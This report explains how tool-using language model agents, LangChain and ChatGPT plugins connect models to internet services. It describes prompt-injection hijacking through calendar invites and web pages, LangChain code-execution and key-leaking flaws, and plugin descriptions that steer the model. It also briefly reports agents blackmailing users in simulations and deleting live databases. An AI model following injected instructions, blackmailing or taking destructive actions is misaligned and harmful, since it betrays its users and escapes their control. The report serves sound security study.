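# Tool-using language model agents: how plugins and orchestration frameworks connect models to internet services, and what this means for automated misuse

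## How a language model acts on the internet

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can open a web page, read a calendar or spend money only when other software finds a request to do so in its output and carries it out. A *tool* is any function outside the model that the model can request, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment. If the software feeds each result back to the model, and the model uses it to choose its next step, the whole system is called an *agent*.

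*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. Following one harmless job from start to finish helps show why.

### One task, step by step

Ana types a message asking her assistant to find an hour on Tuesday when she and Ben are both free, and to email him to suggest it.

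Before the model receives that sentence, the software that runs the loop adds a description of each available tool. Developers write this orchestration code themselves or take it from an *orchestration framework* such as LangChain. The code is part of the *scaffold*, which is all the code, tools and memory built around the model for a given purpose. Each description contains the tool's name, a plain-language explanation of its purpose, and the arguments it needs. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany the user's request, so the model receives each tool as a short passage of text. Descriptions take up room in the prompt and cost money to process, and OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools.

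Ana's agent has two tools, `find_busy_times` and `send_email`. Instead of answering her in prose, the model writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. The usual format is JSON, a way of writing labelled values that most software can read. An invented example:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "find_busy_times",
  "arguments": {
    "people": ["ana@example.org", "ben@example.org"],
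    "from": "2026-12-08T09:00",
    "to": "2026-12-08T17:00"
  }
}
```

The call has not yet changed anyone's calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The orchestration code now checks that a tool of that name exists and that the arguments have the right form. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model's arguments reliably match the tool's description. A well-formed request to email the wrong person still passes these checks. A developer who wants to check what a request would actually do has to add that step, for instance by having Ana approve the message before it is sent.

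The code then sends a request to the calendar service's *API*, the interface through which one program asks another for data or actions. The real calendar API documented in Google's *Freebusy* returns the start and end of each busy period, and the invented result does the same:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "busy": [
    {"start": "2026-12-08T09:00", "end": "2026-12-08T11:30"},
    {"start": "2026-12-08T12:30", "end": "2026-12-08T17:00"}
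  ]
}
```

The code adds this result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which works out that 11:30 to 12:30 is free. The model writes a second call, to `send_email`, with Ben's address in one field and a two-line message in another. The code checks this call too and passes it to the mail service, which sends the email and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a reply telling Ana that the message has been sent. Because that reply contains no tool call, the loop stops.

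Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop as two lines of mathematics:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h( Eₜ₋₁, aₜ )

In the first line, the model *f* produces an action *a* at step *t*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of all actions and results so far, and any memory *M* kept from earlier sessions. The sign ~ means the action is drawn at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. In the second line, the action changes the state of the outside world *E* and produces an observation, *obs*, which is added to the record for the next round. Ana's request and the contents of her calendar, including anything a stranger has written there, are therefore both inputs to the same function.

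`find_busy_times` only reads information, while `send_email` is an *action tool*, meaning that it changes something outside the model, and a sent email can't be taken back. Neither tool is unusual. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an unofficial Google Calendar tool for agents was online in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own to their chat assistants in April and August 2025, respectively.

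Some systems also let a model request several calls at once or, as in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, write a small program that makes the calls and returns a condensed result. OpenAI recommends direct calls when the work needs approval or each result needs fresh judgment from the model.

### Whose authority the agent uses

A mail service sends a message only if the request includes a *credential*, a secret string proving that the request is authorised. Ana could give the agent her password, as web applications used to ask users to do. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application has to store the password. It gets access to everything the password opens, for as long as the password lasts. Ana can shut out one application only by changing her password, which shuts out all the others.

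OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token. The agent's software sends Ana to a sign-in page that the mail service trusts. She logs in and approves a specific kind of access, and the software receives a token with a limited scope and lifetime, which it presents with each request. The software may also receive a refresh token that it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so Ana's permission can remain in effect long after her meeting with Ben.

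The token's scope determines what it permits. Google offers one Gmail scope that lets an application send email on the user's behalf, another that lets it only read messages and settings, and a third that lets it send email and read or permanently delete anything in the mailbox. Ana's task needs the first. Even that narrow scope allows an application to send a thousand notes to strangers as well as one note to a colleague, so any limit on recipients, wording or volume has to be set elsewhere.

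The model does not have to see the access token, because the orchestration code can attach it after the model writes the call. In Anthropic's design, the model receives only the tool's description and its result. Users are often less careful with credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, reports that users across industries give agents their own passwords, API keys and session cookies. The agent's actions then look identical to the user's in every audit log, so an investigator cannot tell them apart.

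Instead of impersonating a user, an agent can act by delegation, with a credential that identifies both the user and the agent. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working draft for internet standards, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose an access token with separate fields for the agent and the user, so that a service can recognise the agent and treat it differently. They also argue that a click on "approve" in the agent's own window should not count as authorisation unless the server that issues the tokens confirms it.

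An approval window can't be relied on to stop misuse by the person running the agent, because it is part of the orchestration code and whoever controls that code can delete it. Labels on tokens also have limits, because a service may be able to read an agent's identifier without knowing who is behind it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, relied on a registration method that let any client sign itself up, with no link to a real developer or organisation.

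### Who can see what

Four parties take part in Ana's task, and each has a different view of it.

| Party | What it holds | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | The prompt, the tool descriptions, every call and every result that returns to the model |
| Whoever runs the orchestration code | The loop, the list of tools, usually the credentials | All of the above, plus any approvals and any other agents running alongside |
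| Tool operator | The code behind the tool, sometimes a further credential for the service | The arguments of calls to that tool, and the results |
| Service at the far end | Ana's calendar and mailbox, and the rules for access to them | Requests with a valid token, and the email itself |

One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, so it sees both the request and the execution. The chain can also be longer than the table shows. For example, a separate tool operator may receive Ana's request under one credential and then contact the calendar service under another.

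The model provider has an incomplete view of what an agent does, though it seems to have the best one after the person running the code, since nearly all the text passes through its machines. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, reports that the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single session. The researchers could see Anthropic's model, Claude, order financial trades but could not tell whether the trades took place, and they believe that many of the apparent data thefts in their sample were security tests. If someone runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, no provider sees anything.

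The email service can confirm that a message went out, and to whom, but it has neither Ana's instruction nor the record of steps that led to it. The provider may have a record of what Ana intended but not of what happened. South adds that services often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own.

### Autonomy and scale

People often call agents "powerful" without distinguishing autonomy from scale. *Autonomy* is how much an agent does between human decisions. *Scale* is how many targets or tasks one person can pursue at once, and at what cost.

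A simple measure of autonomy is agent hours per human minute, which is the number of hours the agent works divided by the number of minutes a person spends instructing, checking and correcting it. If Ana takes one minute to type her request and the agent finishes in 30 seconds, the figure is less than 0.01. An agent that works for three hours on six minutes of human attention scores 0.5. The figure depends on the whole set-up, and Stein likewise says that autonomy in general depends on how people configure the system, not on which tools it has. For example, the same coding agent can stop for approval at every step or run through dozens of steps from a single prompt.

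The nearest published data measure only the agent's working time, the numerator in agent hours per human minute. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls this measure an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a faster model does the same work in less time and so appears less autonomous. Agent hours per human minute has the same problem.

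The time people spend supervising agents is harder to observe. New Claude Code users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which still takes time. On Anthropic's public API, people supervised harder tasks less, with some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The researchers treat these estimates as upper bounds.

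The measure of scale is targets per person, meaning the number of separate people, companies or systems that one operator can pursue in a given period, considered alongside the cost of each. Ana's task has one target, Ben.

Scale and autonomy are rough working measures, not established metrics, but they help distinguish cases that look similar. A script that sends the same junk message to a million addresses has enormous scale but almost no autonomy, because it makes no choices. An agent that spends a night probing one company's network has a lot of autonomy but only one target. An operator who can run a hundred such agents at once has both, and can give each target individual attention that used to take a person a full working day.

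### Three ways harm can arise

In the simplest case, *operator misuse*, the person who runs the agent intends the harm. Suppose Ana uses her two tools to send false invoices to everyone in her address book. The calls are well formed, the token is valid, and the agent does what Ana asked, so every part of the system works as designed.

In *hijacking*, an outsider causes harm by getting someone else's agent to act for them. The usual method is *prompt injection*, in which the outsider hides instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a stranger might send Ana a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward her recent mail. NIST, the US standards agency, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, where "indirect" means that the instructions arrive through data rather than from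 the user. Ana is the victim here, and the attacker uses her credentials through the agent without seeing them.

Agents can also cause harm when no person involved is malicious. An agent may make a mistake, such as emailing the wrong person. Stein cites agents in real use that accidentally deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its user wanted. Stein notes that misaligned agents have blackmailed their users in simulations.

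An observer cannot tell from the action alone which of these has occurred. In an example from Siu and colleagues, deleting a file is routine cleanup if the instruction comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page. They propose four tests for a secure action. The agent's goal must be one that the user authorised, the action must serve that goal, the instruction must come from an authenticated source, and information must flow only where permissions allow. These tests work well against hijacking but much less well against operator misuse, because someone who writes all the instructions and holds valid credentials could run a fraud and pass all four.

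When the US government asked for information on the security of agents in the Federal Register (2026), its list of new risks also left out operators who mean to do harm. The list had three kinds of risk: attacks on models through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm anyway, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives.

The discussion below focuses mainly on operator misuse and hijacking. These call for different defences because an agent's owner wants to stop a hijacking but not their own misuse.

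## 2021 to early 2023: research prototypes and LangChain

Ana's assistant relies on a model that can write a usable tool call and interpret the result. Most language models of 2021 had not been trained to do either. Between December 2021 and February 2023, four research projects gave models these abilities in different ways, and the work needed to add a new tool fell from thousands of human demonstrations to a few examples in a prompt. LangChain, released in the middle of this period, put the same ideas into free software that any programmer could install.

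### WebGPT: a model that browses

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details. It replied with one command from a short list, which let it search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find words on the page, quote a passage or stop. Software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. When browsing ended, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

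GPT-3 could not do this without further training on the browser's commands. People used the same browser to produce about 6,000 demonstrations, mostly answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

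WebGPT could send searches and follow existing links but could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues rated the risk as very low because the model could change almost nothing. They wrote that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model stumbled on it. They argued that the burden of proving safety should grow as models with web access became more capable.

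### MRKL: a model that routes

The Israeli company AI21 Labs designed a system that could use many tools, whereas WebGPT had only one. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022; MRKL is pronounced "miracle") describes a router, a small neural network that reads each request and sends it to one of a set of expert modules. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. If no expert fits, the request goes to a general-purpose language model. To add an expert, a developer retrains only the router, which takes much less computation than retraining a large model.

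The hard part is turning a loosely worded request into the exact arguments a program needs. Karpas and colleagues studied this with arithmetic. They trained their system on single-digit additions and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits, and it got every addition right. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones.

A calculator does not make arithmetic mistakes, so any error meant that the neural network had passed it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. These errors became more common when the wording changed, and a version trained only on digits scored 16% when the test spelled the numbers out as words. An agent that sends a well-formed email to the wrong person has the same weakness.

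### ReAct: reasoning, action, observation

In their main experiments for *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, without special training and put one to six worked examples in its prompt. Each example cycled through a *thought* in plain language, an *action*, and the resulting *observation*.

For factual questions, the model had three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submits the answer. Here is an invented trace for the question "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?"

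| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need the architect's name, then his birthplace. | `search[Sydney Opera House]` | The building is the work of the Danish architect Jørn Utzon. |
| The architect is Jørn Utzon. I'll look him up. | `search[Jørn Utzon]` | Utzon was a Danish architect. |
| That gives his country but no city. | `lookup[born]` | Utzon was born in Copenhagen. |
| I have the answer. | `finish[Copenhagen]` | |

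Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of everything the model could write. A thought is an action from *L*. It changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step.

The researchers compared ReAct with two stripped-down versions of the same prompts. The reasoning-only version, known as chain-of-thought prompting, keeps the thoughts but cannot look anything up. The acting-only version keeps the actions and drops the thoughts.

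| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several Wikipedia passages) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop (buying a suitable product in a simulated shop) | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across the six, and its worst prompt, at 48%, still beat the best acting-only prompt. Human experts had a success rate of 59.6% on WebShop.

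On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly lower than reasoning alone. To find out why, the researchers read 200 of the answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and unhelpful search results caused another 23%. The highest score on HotpotQA, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it found no answer in time, taking a majority vote among reasoning-only answers.

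It is less clear that the thoughts themselves produced the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt performance. The original set-up is consistent with this explanation, because the prompt for each type of household task contained examples of that type. Either way, the format was useful to programmers because software can easily extract an action from the text and run it.

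Yao and colleagues limited their agent to Wikipedia and a simulated shop where it could not make real purchases. They warned that a model connected to a wider range of services might look up private information or take harmful actions.

### Toolformer: a model trained to insert calls

ReAct's examples take up space in every prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a fairly small model, GPT-J (6.7 billion parameters), to call tools. It had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system.

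The model produced most of its own training data. Starting from a few human examples for each tool, it went through ordinary web text and proposed places where a call might help. Software ran every proposed call and kept only the useful ones. An invented sentence shows the result:

`The club filled 45 of its 60 seats, or [Calculator(45 / 60) → 0.75] 75%.`

A call is useful if its result makes the following words easier to predict. The researchers kept a call when

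L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has both the call and the result. L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much the result must reduce the error for the call to be kept. In the example, a model that has just read "0.75" can easily predict "75%", so the call stays. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the annotated text. When the trained model writes a call, software pauses it at the arrow, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

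With its calculator, Toolformer scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, against 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. But it trailed GPT-3 on open questions that required Wikipedia searches. It also could not have done Ana's task. Its training data treated each tool call separately, so it never learned to use one tool's result as the input to another, and it could not refine a search that returned poor results.

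### What LangChain packaged

Harrison Chase launched LangChain in October 2022, the month of the ReAct paper and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *What is LangChain?*, an IBM guide by Bergmann and Stryker, it was the fastest-growing open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub by June 2023. LangChain drew a good deal on the research. One of its early standard agents was named `zero-shot-react-description`, and its code was in a folder named `mrkl`.

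The parts fit together as in this sketch, which simplifies LangChain's real commands:

```python
model    = ModelA(api_key=...)
tools    = [search_wikipedia, read_calendar]
template = "Tools you may use: {tools}. Request: {request}"
memory   = KeepLastMessages(10)

agent = Agent(model, tools, template, memory)
agent.run("When is Ben free on Tuesday?")
```

A *prompt template* is reusable text with blanks for the tool descriptions and the user's request. A model retains nothing between calls, so the *memory* component adds earlier messages back into the prompt. It can include all of them, a summary, or only the most recent ones.

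LangChain can combine these parts into a *chain* or an *agent*. In a chain, the programmer fixes the order of the steps, and the output of each step becomes the input of the next. In an agent, the model chooses the order. The last line of the sketch starts the *executor*, the loop that runs the agent. It works like the loop that handled Ana's request, but it also stops if it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

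Almost everything the program can do depends on the second line. If a developer replaces `read_calendar` with `send_email`, the program can email Ben instead of reporting on his diary, with no change to the loop or the template. If the developer runs the final line once for every name in a list, the program emails everyone on it.

The first line is just as easy to change. Bergmann and Stryker describe switching models with minimal changes to the code, which helps developers compare quality and cost. Switching also helps an operator after a model provider closes their account, as long as another model is capable enough and doesn't refuse the task.

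To connect a model to Google Drive by hand, a programmer has to study the API and write code to sign in, request files, handle errors and convert the contents to text. A prebuilt integration already includes this code, so the programmer installs it and supplies a credential. LangChain has integrations for Dropbox, Google Drive, Notion and many other services, along with ready-made tools for Google Search and Wolfram Alpha. These integrations and tools make it easier for people to use access they already have, whether they obtained the credential honestly or stole it. In 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins offered a similar convenience to people who do not program.

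### When the model's text runs as code

LangChain's `llm_math` chain answered maths questions by asking the model to turn each one into Python code, running the code and returning the result. The design relied on the model writing only maths code, but a user could word the input to make the model write a different program, which the chain would also run. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers every version of LangChain up to 0.0.131.

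NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a report from one of the teams that independently found the problem, gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Someone first reported it publicly to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a catalogue entry at the end of March because LangChain had not dealt with the problem promptly. LangChain version 0.0.141 blocked the attack NVIDIA's team had used.

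NVIDIA found two related flaws in other chains. In one, a user could make the chain fetch a web address they chose from inside the network where it ran. In the other, a user could run their own commands on a connected database. Neither chain ran Python code from the model, so removing Python would not have solved the underlying problem, which was that the software passed the model's text to a powerful service as though the programmer had written it.

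NVIDIA traces this to the fact that a prompt mixes instructions and data in one stretch of text, whereas conventional software can keep them apart. The team therefore advises developers to treat everything a model writes as potentially malicious. It also proposes that each call to a service get only the privileges of the least trusted party whose text entered the prompt. If Ana's agent has read an invitation from a stranger, its next call should have no more privileges than the stranger has. The rule is sound, but an agent that reads email from strangers would lose most of its usefulness under it.

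The repairs to LangChain's maths chain show how hard it is to safely run text written by a model as code. LangChain replaced Python's general command for running code with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that attackers could run arbitrary code through numexpr as well, and LangChain later made the library optional. Safety's *LangChain Experimental Eval Injection vulnerability* (2024) reports the same defect in a newer chain for symbolic maths. That chain passed untrusted input to a function that used Python's `eval`, which runs text as code.

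In July 2023, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a catalogued vulnerability into a new package, `langchain_experimental`. The package carries a warning that some of its code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. This made the danger clearer to developers but did not remove it. Safety's *langchain-experimental* lists a 2024 flaw that let attackers bypass the fix for an earlier one.

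Other frameworks had similar problems. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an early study that found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which let outsiders run code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in software built around language models. The two counts used different methods, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

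### The December 2025 flaw

Developers could avoid the flaws of 2023 by not using particular chains. In December 2025, the security company Cyata (2025) described a flaw in `langchain-core`, the package that the rest of LangChain depends on.

The flaw was in LangChain's serialisation, which converts a program's objects into text for storage or transmission and rebuilds them later. LangChain marks its own objects in that text with the label `lc`, but its code did not check for the same label in ordinary data. If a model's reply included data with that label, perhaps because of a prompt injection on a web page, LangChain could save it as data and later rebuild it as a trusted object.

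LangChain limited which objects the software could rebuild, but an attacker could still misuse the permitted ones. Until the fix, the rebuilding function could by default read secrets from environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. One permitted object contacted a web address as soon as the software created it. An attacker could combine the two to send a stolen key to their own server without seeing the model's reply. Cyata found that code execution was possible under some conditions but could not trigger it through rebuilding alone.

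OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixes. LangChain acknowledged Cyata's report within a day, published the advisory about three weeks later and changed the default for reading secrets. Cyata counted 12 vulnerable routes through the software, including common ones for logging and message history. It also cited about 98 million LangChain downloads in the preceding month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of applications at risk must have been much smaller.

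These are mainly hijacking flaws, since an operator who means harm already controls the code and has no need of them.

### Graphs, saved state and approval

The original executor suited short jobs. If the program crashed partway through, the developer had to start again unless they had written extra code to save its progress. The program also had to keep running while it waited for human approval.

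LangGraph, LangChain's later framework, represents the work as a graph in which each node is a step, such as calling the model or running a tool. The connections between nodes determine which step can come next. A shared record, the *state*, passes from node to node, and LangGraph can save a copy after each step. In Ana's case, one node might draft the email to Ben and the next might wait for her approval. The program can then shut down overnight and resume from the saved state when she clicks "approve" in the morning.

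LangGraph and LangChain both reached version 1.0 in October 2025, and LangChain 1.0 builds its standard agents on LangGraph. Saved state makes long unattended jobs more practical because nobody has to restart them after a fault. Approval steps instead bring a person back in, but only where the developer includes them.

### Rival frameworks and the complaint about layers

By 2026 developers could choose among many frameworks that run much the same loop. They differ mostly in how they divide up work and how closely they tie a program to one company's models.

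| Framework | How it organises work | Choice of models |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Fixed chains, or graphs that can branch, pause and resume | Most providers |
| AutoGen (Microsoft) | Agents that send one another messages, as in a group conversation | Several providers |
| CrewAI | A team of agents with roles such as researcher or editor | Several providers |
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | The loop behind Claude Code, with sub-agents and checks before each tool call | Anthropic's own |
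| OpenAI Agents SDK | Agents that hand tasks to one another, with checks on inputs and outputs | Mainly OpenAI's, though others work |
| Agent Development Kit (Google) | Agents in a hierarchy, some following a fixed order | Mainly Google's, though others work |

Microsoft has moved new development from AutoGen to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Systems with several agents have an extra weak point, because one agent may trust a message that an outsider has planted in another. Researchers have tested this in several of these frameworks.

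A common complaint about LangChain is that it wraps a simple loop in too many layers. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) argues that LangChain's many packages hide which code runs and when, so fixing a fault takes considerable expertise. It also criticises CrewAI for poor logging and Anthropic's kit for tying developers to one supplier. Roman and Roman have an interest in this argument because they make a competing framework, but the basic loop is indeed short.

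Bergmann and Stryker concede that LangChain's approach may limit how finely an expert can customise a program, but argue that it lets specialists and newcomers build a working prototype quickly. Roman and Roman's design partly supports this, since it also has a layer that translates between model providers, which lets a programmer change models by editing one line. They disagree with Bergmann and Stryker about how many layers are worth having.

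The December 2025 flaw gives each side some support. A developer could have used one of the 12 vulnerable routes just by turning on a logging feature, without knowing that it rebuilt objects from text. But LangChain could repair the shared code once and offer the fix to everyone, while a developer who writes their own loop has to find and fix its mistakes alone.

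## 2023 to early 2024: ChatGPT plugins, Auto-GPT and function calling

In early 2023, connecting a language model to an outside service still took some programming, even with LangChain. On 23 March, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users do it by choosing a plugin from a list. Within weeks, hobbyists were running agents that set their own tasks, and in June OpenAI released models trained to write tool calls, a feature known as function calling. OpenAI closed the plugin store after a year, but function calling is still the usual way to connect a model to a tool.

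### How a plugin worked

A plugin was a packaged description of a service that ChatGPT could call. The service itself stayed on its owner's servers. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its launch announcement, OpenAI asked developers to write two files to go with their API. The first was a *manifest*, like this invented one for a shared diary:

```json
{
  "name_for_human": "Shared Diary",
  "name_for_model": "shared_diary",
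  "description_for_human": "Find a time to meet.",
  "description_for_model": "Finds times when several people are free.",
  "auth": { "type": "oauth" },
  "api": { "type": "openapi", "url": "/openapi.json" }
}
```

Users read one description and the model received the other, so the two could differ. The last line points to the second file, which documents the API in a standard format called OpenAPI. This file lists each operation the service offers, with a short summary and the data it needs and returns. The diary might have one operation to find free times and another to add a meeting.

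Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, trace a request through the system. The user first installed the plugin from OpenAI's store. If the service needed to identify the user, it could send them to its own login page to grant access through OAuth, as Ana did for her mailbox. The business school MIT Sloan warned its users that OpenAI did not verify these outside services, and noted that one conversation could use at most three plugins.

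OpenAI's software then added the plugin's description and its list of operations to the model's prompt, in a message hidden from the user. For each request, the model decided from the description whether the plugin was relevant. If it was, the model used the summaries to choose an operation and filled in the arguments. It could also send details the user had not typed, such as their country and state.

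The model's choice of plugin therefore depended on how it interpreted written text, but developers were unsure which text it used. In *Difference between description for model and the openapi info plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer noted that the documentation seemed to give both files the same purpose. A reply in another thread, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, said that both mattered and advised developers to use all the space available for descriptions.

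Ana's agent used the same loop, but here OpenAI ran the orchestration code. A ChatGPT user could not remove a check from it.

### One plugin for 5,000 apps

Twelve companies built the first plugins. Most connected ChatGPT to a single business, such as Expedia for travel or OpenTable for restaurant bookings. Zapier, which sells software for automating work across other companies' apps, connected ChatGPT to more than 5,000 apps, including Slack and Google Sheets. Its customers used the plugin to reply to emails from inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman demonstrated it by posting to Twitter.

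OpenAI accepted the Zapier plugin without examining each of the thousands of services it connected to ChatGPT. Because this one plugin could reach so many apps, the limit of three plugins per conversation did little to restrict access. What the plugin could do varied from user to user, because it depended on which accounts each person had connected to Zapier. It gave nobody access to an account they could not already open.

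About a week later, Anthropic gave its model access to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* said OpenAI's launch had probably put pressure on Anthropic, but offered only the timing as evidence. It also objected to plugins in general because they would give future autonomous systems easy access to the real world.

### The risks OpenAI named, and its safeguards

OpenAI acknowledged at launch that plugins could help people who wanted to "defraud, mislead, or abuse others". Its testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent and spam emails, carry out prompt injection, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI therefore knew about the risks of both operator misuse and hijacking before it released plugins.

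OpenAI applied the most specific safeguards to the two plugins it ran itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. The browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. It also used Bing's safe mode, ran separately from OpenAI's other systems and limited how much traffic it sent to websites. The code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox with no internet access and limited computing resources.

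These restrictions would have made many outside plugins useless, because a plugin that books a table, for example, has to send data. For these plugins, OpenAI relied more on review, rules for developers and a gradual release that started with a small group of users. Developers had to ask users to confirm POST requests, which send data to a service and may change something there. Iqbal and colleagues list other rules, such as a requirement to use encrypted connections and a ban on contacting any domain except the plugin's own. They judged the rules insufficient and cited evidence that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

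A confirmation step can protect a user if a plugin tries to send an email the user didn't ask for. It can't stop someone from deliberately sending false invoices, because they will approve them, but it does slow them down if they have to approve each invoice separately.

Some of the outside experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI told the Financial Times (2023) that they too were concerned about connecting language models to outside sources through plugins. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, said that the model had no memory and did not learn from use, but that internet access could make it a very powerful system. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launch.

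### What researchers found in the plugin store

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined the plugin store between June and July 2023. They began with a list of possible attacks, drawn partly from earlier research on phone apps, websites and smart-home devices. They downloaded the manifests of 268 plugins, along with their API files and privacy policies, and read them by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of these attacks, they installed it and tested it. They revised the list as they went, adding attacks they had not thought of and correcting entries that turned out to be infeasible.

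The final list has 16 goals that an attacker might have, and the researchers found at least one plugin with the potential for 12 of them. The largest groups, and the two most serious small ones, were these:

| Attacker's goal | Victim | Plugins with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate users, for example with false or harmful recommendations | User | 37 |
| Collect more personal data than necessary | User | 35 |
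| Take over an account on another service | User | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | Other plugins | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | Other plugins | 12 |
| Take control of the conversation | ChatGPT | 6 |
| Take over the user's computer | User | 2 |

One plugin can appear in several rows. The counts show what plugins could have done, and the researchers stress that the cause may have been a bug or careless design. They carried out no attacks and did not establish that any developer was malicious.

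Some plugins required users to trust them with sensitive information. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote servers, prompted users to type their passwords or private keys into the chat. PDF Exporter received the text of the conversations it turned into documents. In the researchers' test, that text included login details, although the plugin's privacy policy said it did not collect personal information.

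Other problems came from the plugin descriptions written for the model. Expedia's description included an instruction to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for any travel question. When two rival travel plugins were also switched on, ChatGPT sent the researchers' requests to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred. The description for AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply only in English. ChatGPT then answered an Urdu question in English, even though the user had not called the plugin. The effect was harmless, but a malicious developer could have used the same space to give harmful instructions.

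OpenAI told the researchers that it appreciated their work but did not consider the issues a security risk to its platform, and the researchers disagreed. The developer of at least one plugin had already reported its problem to OpenAI, which had not fixed it, although no one else could.

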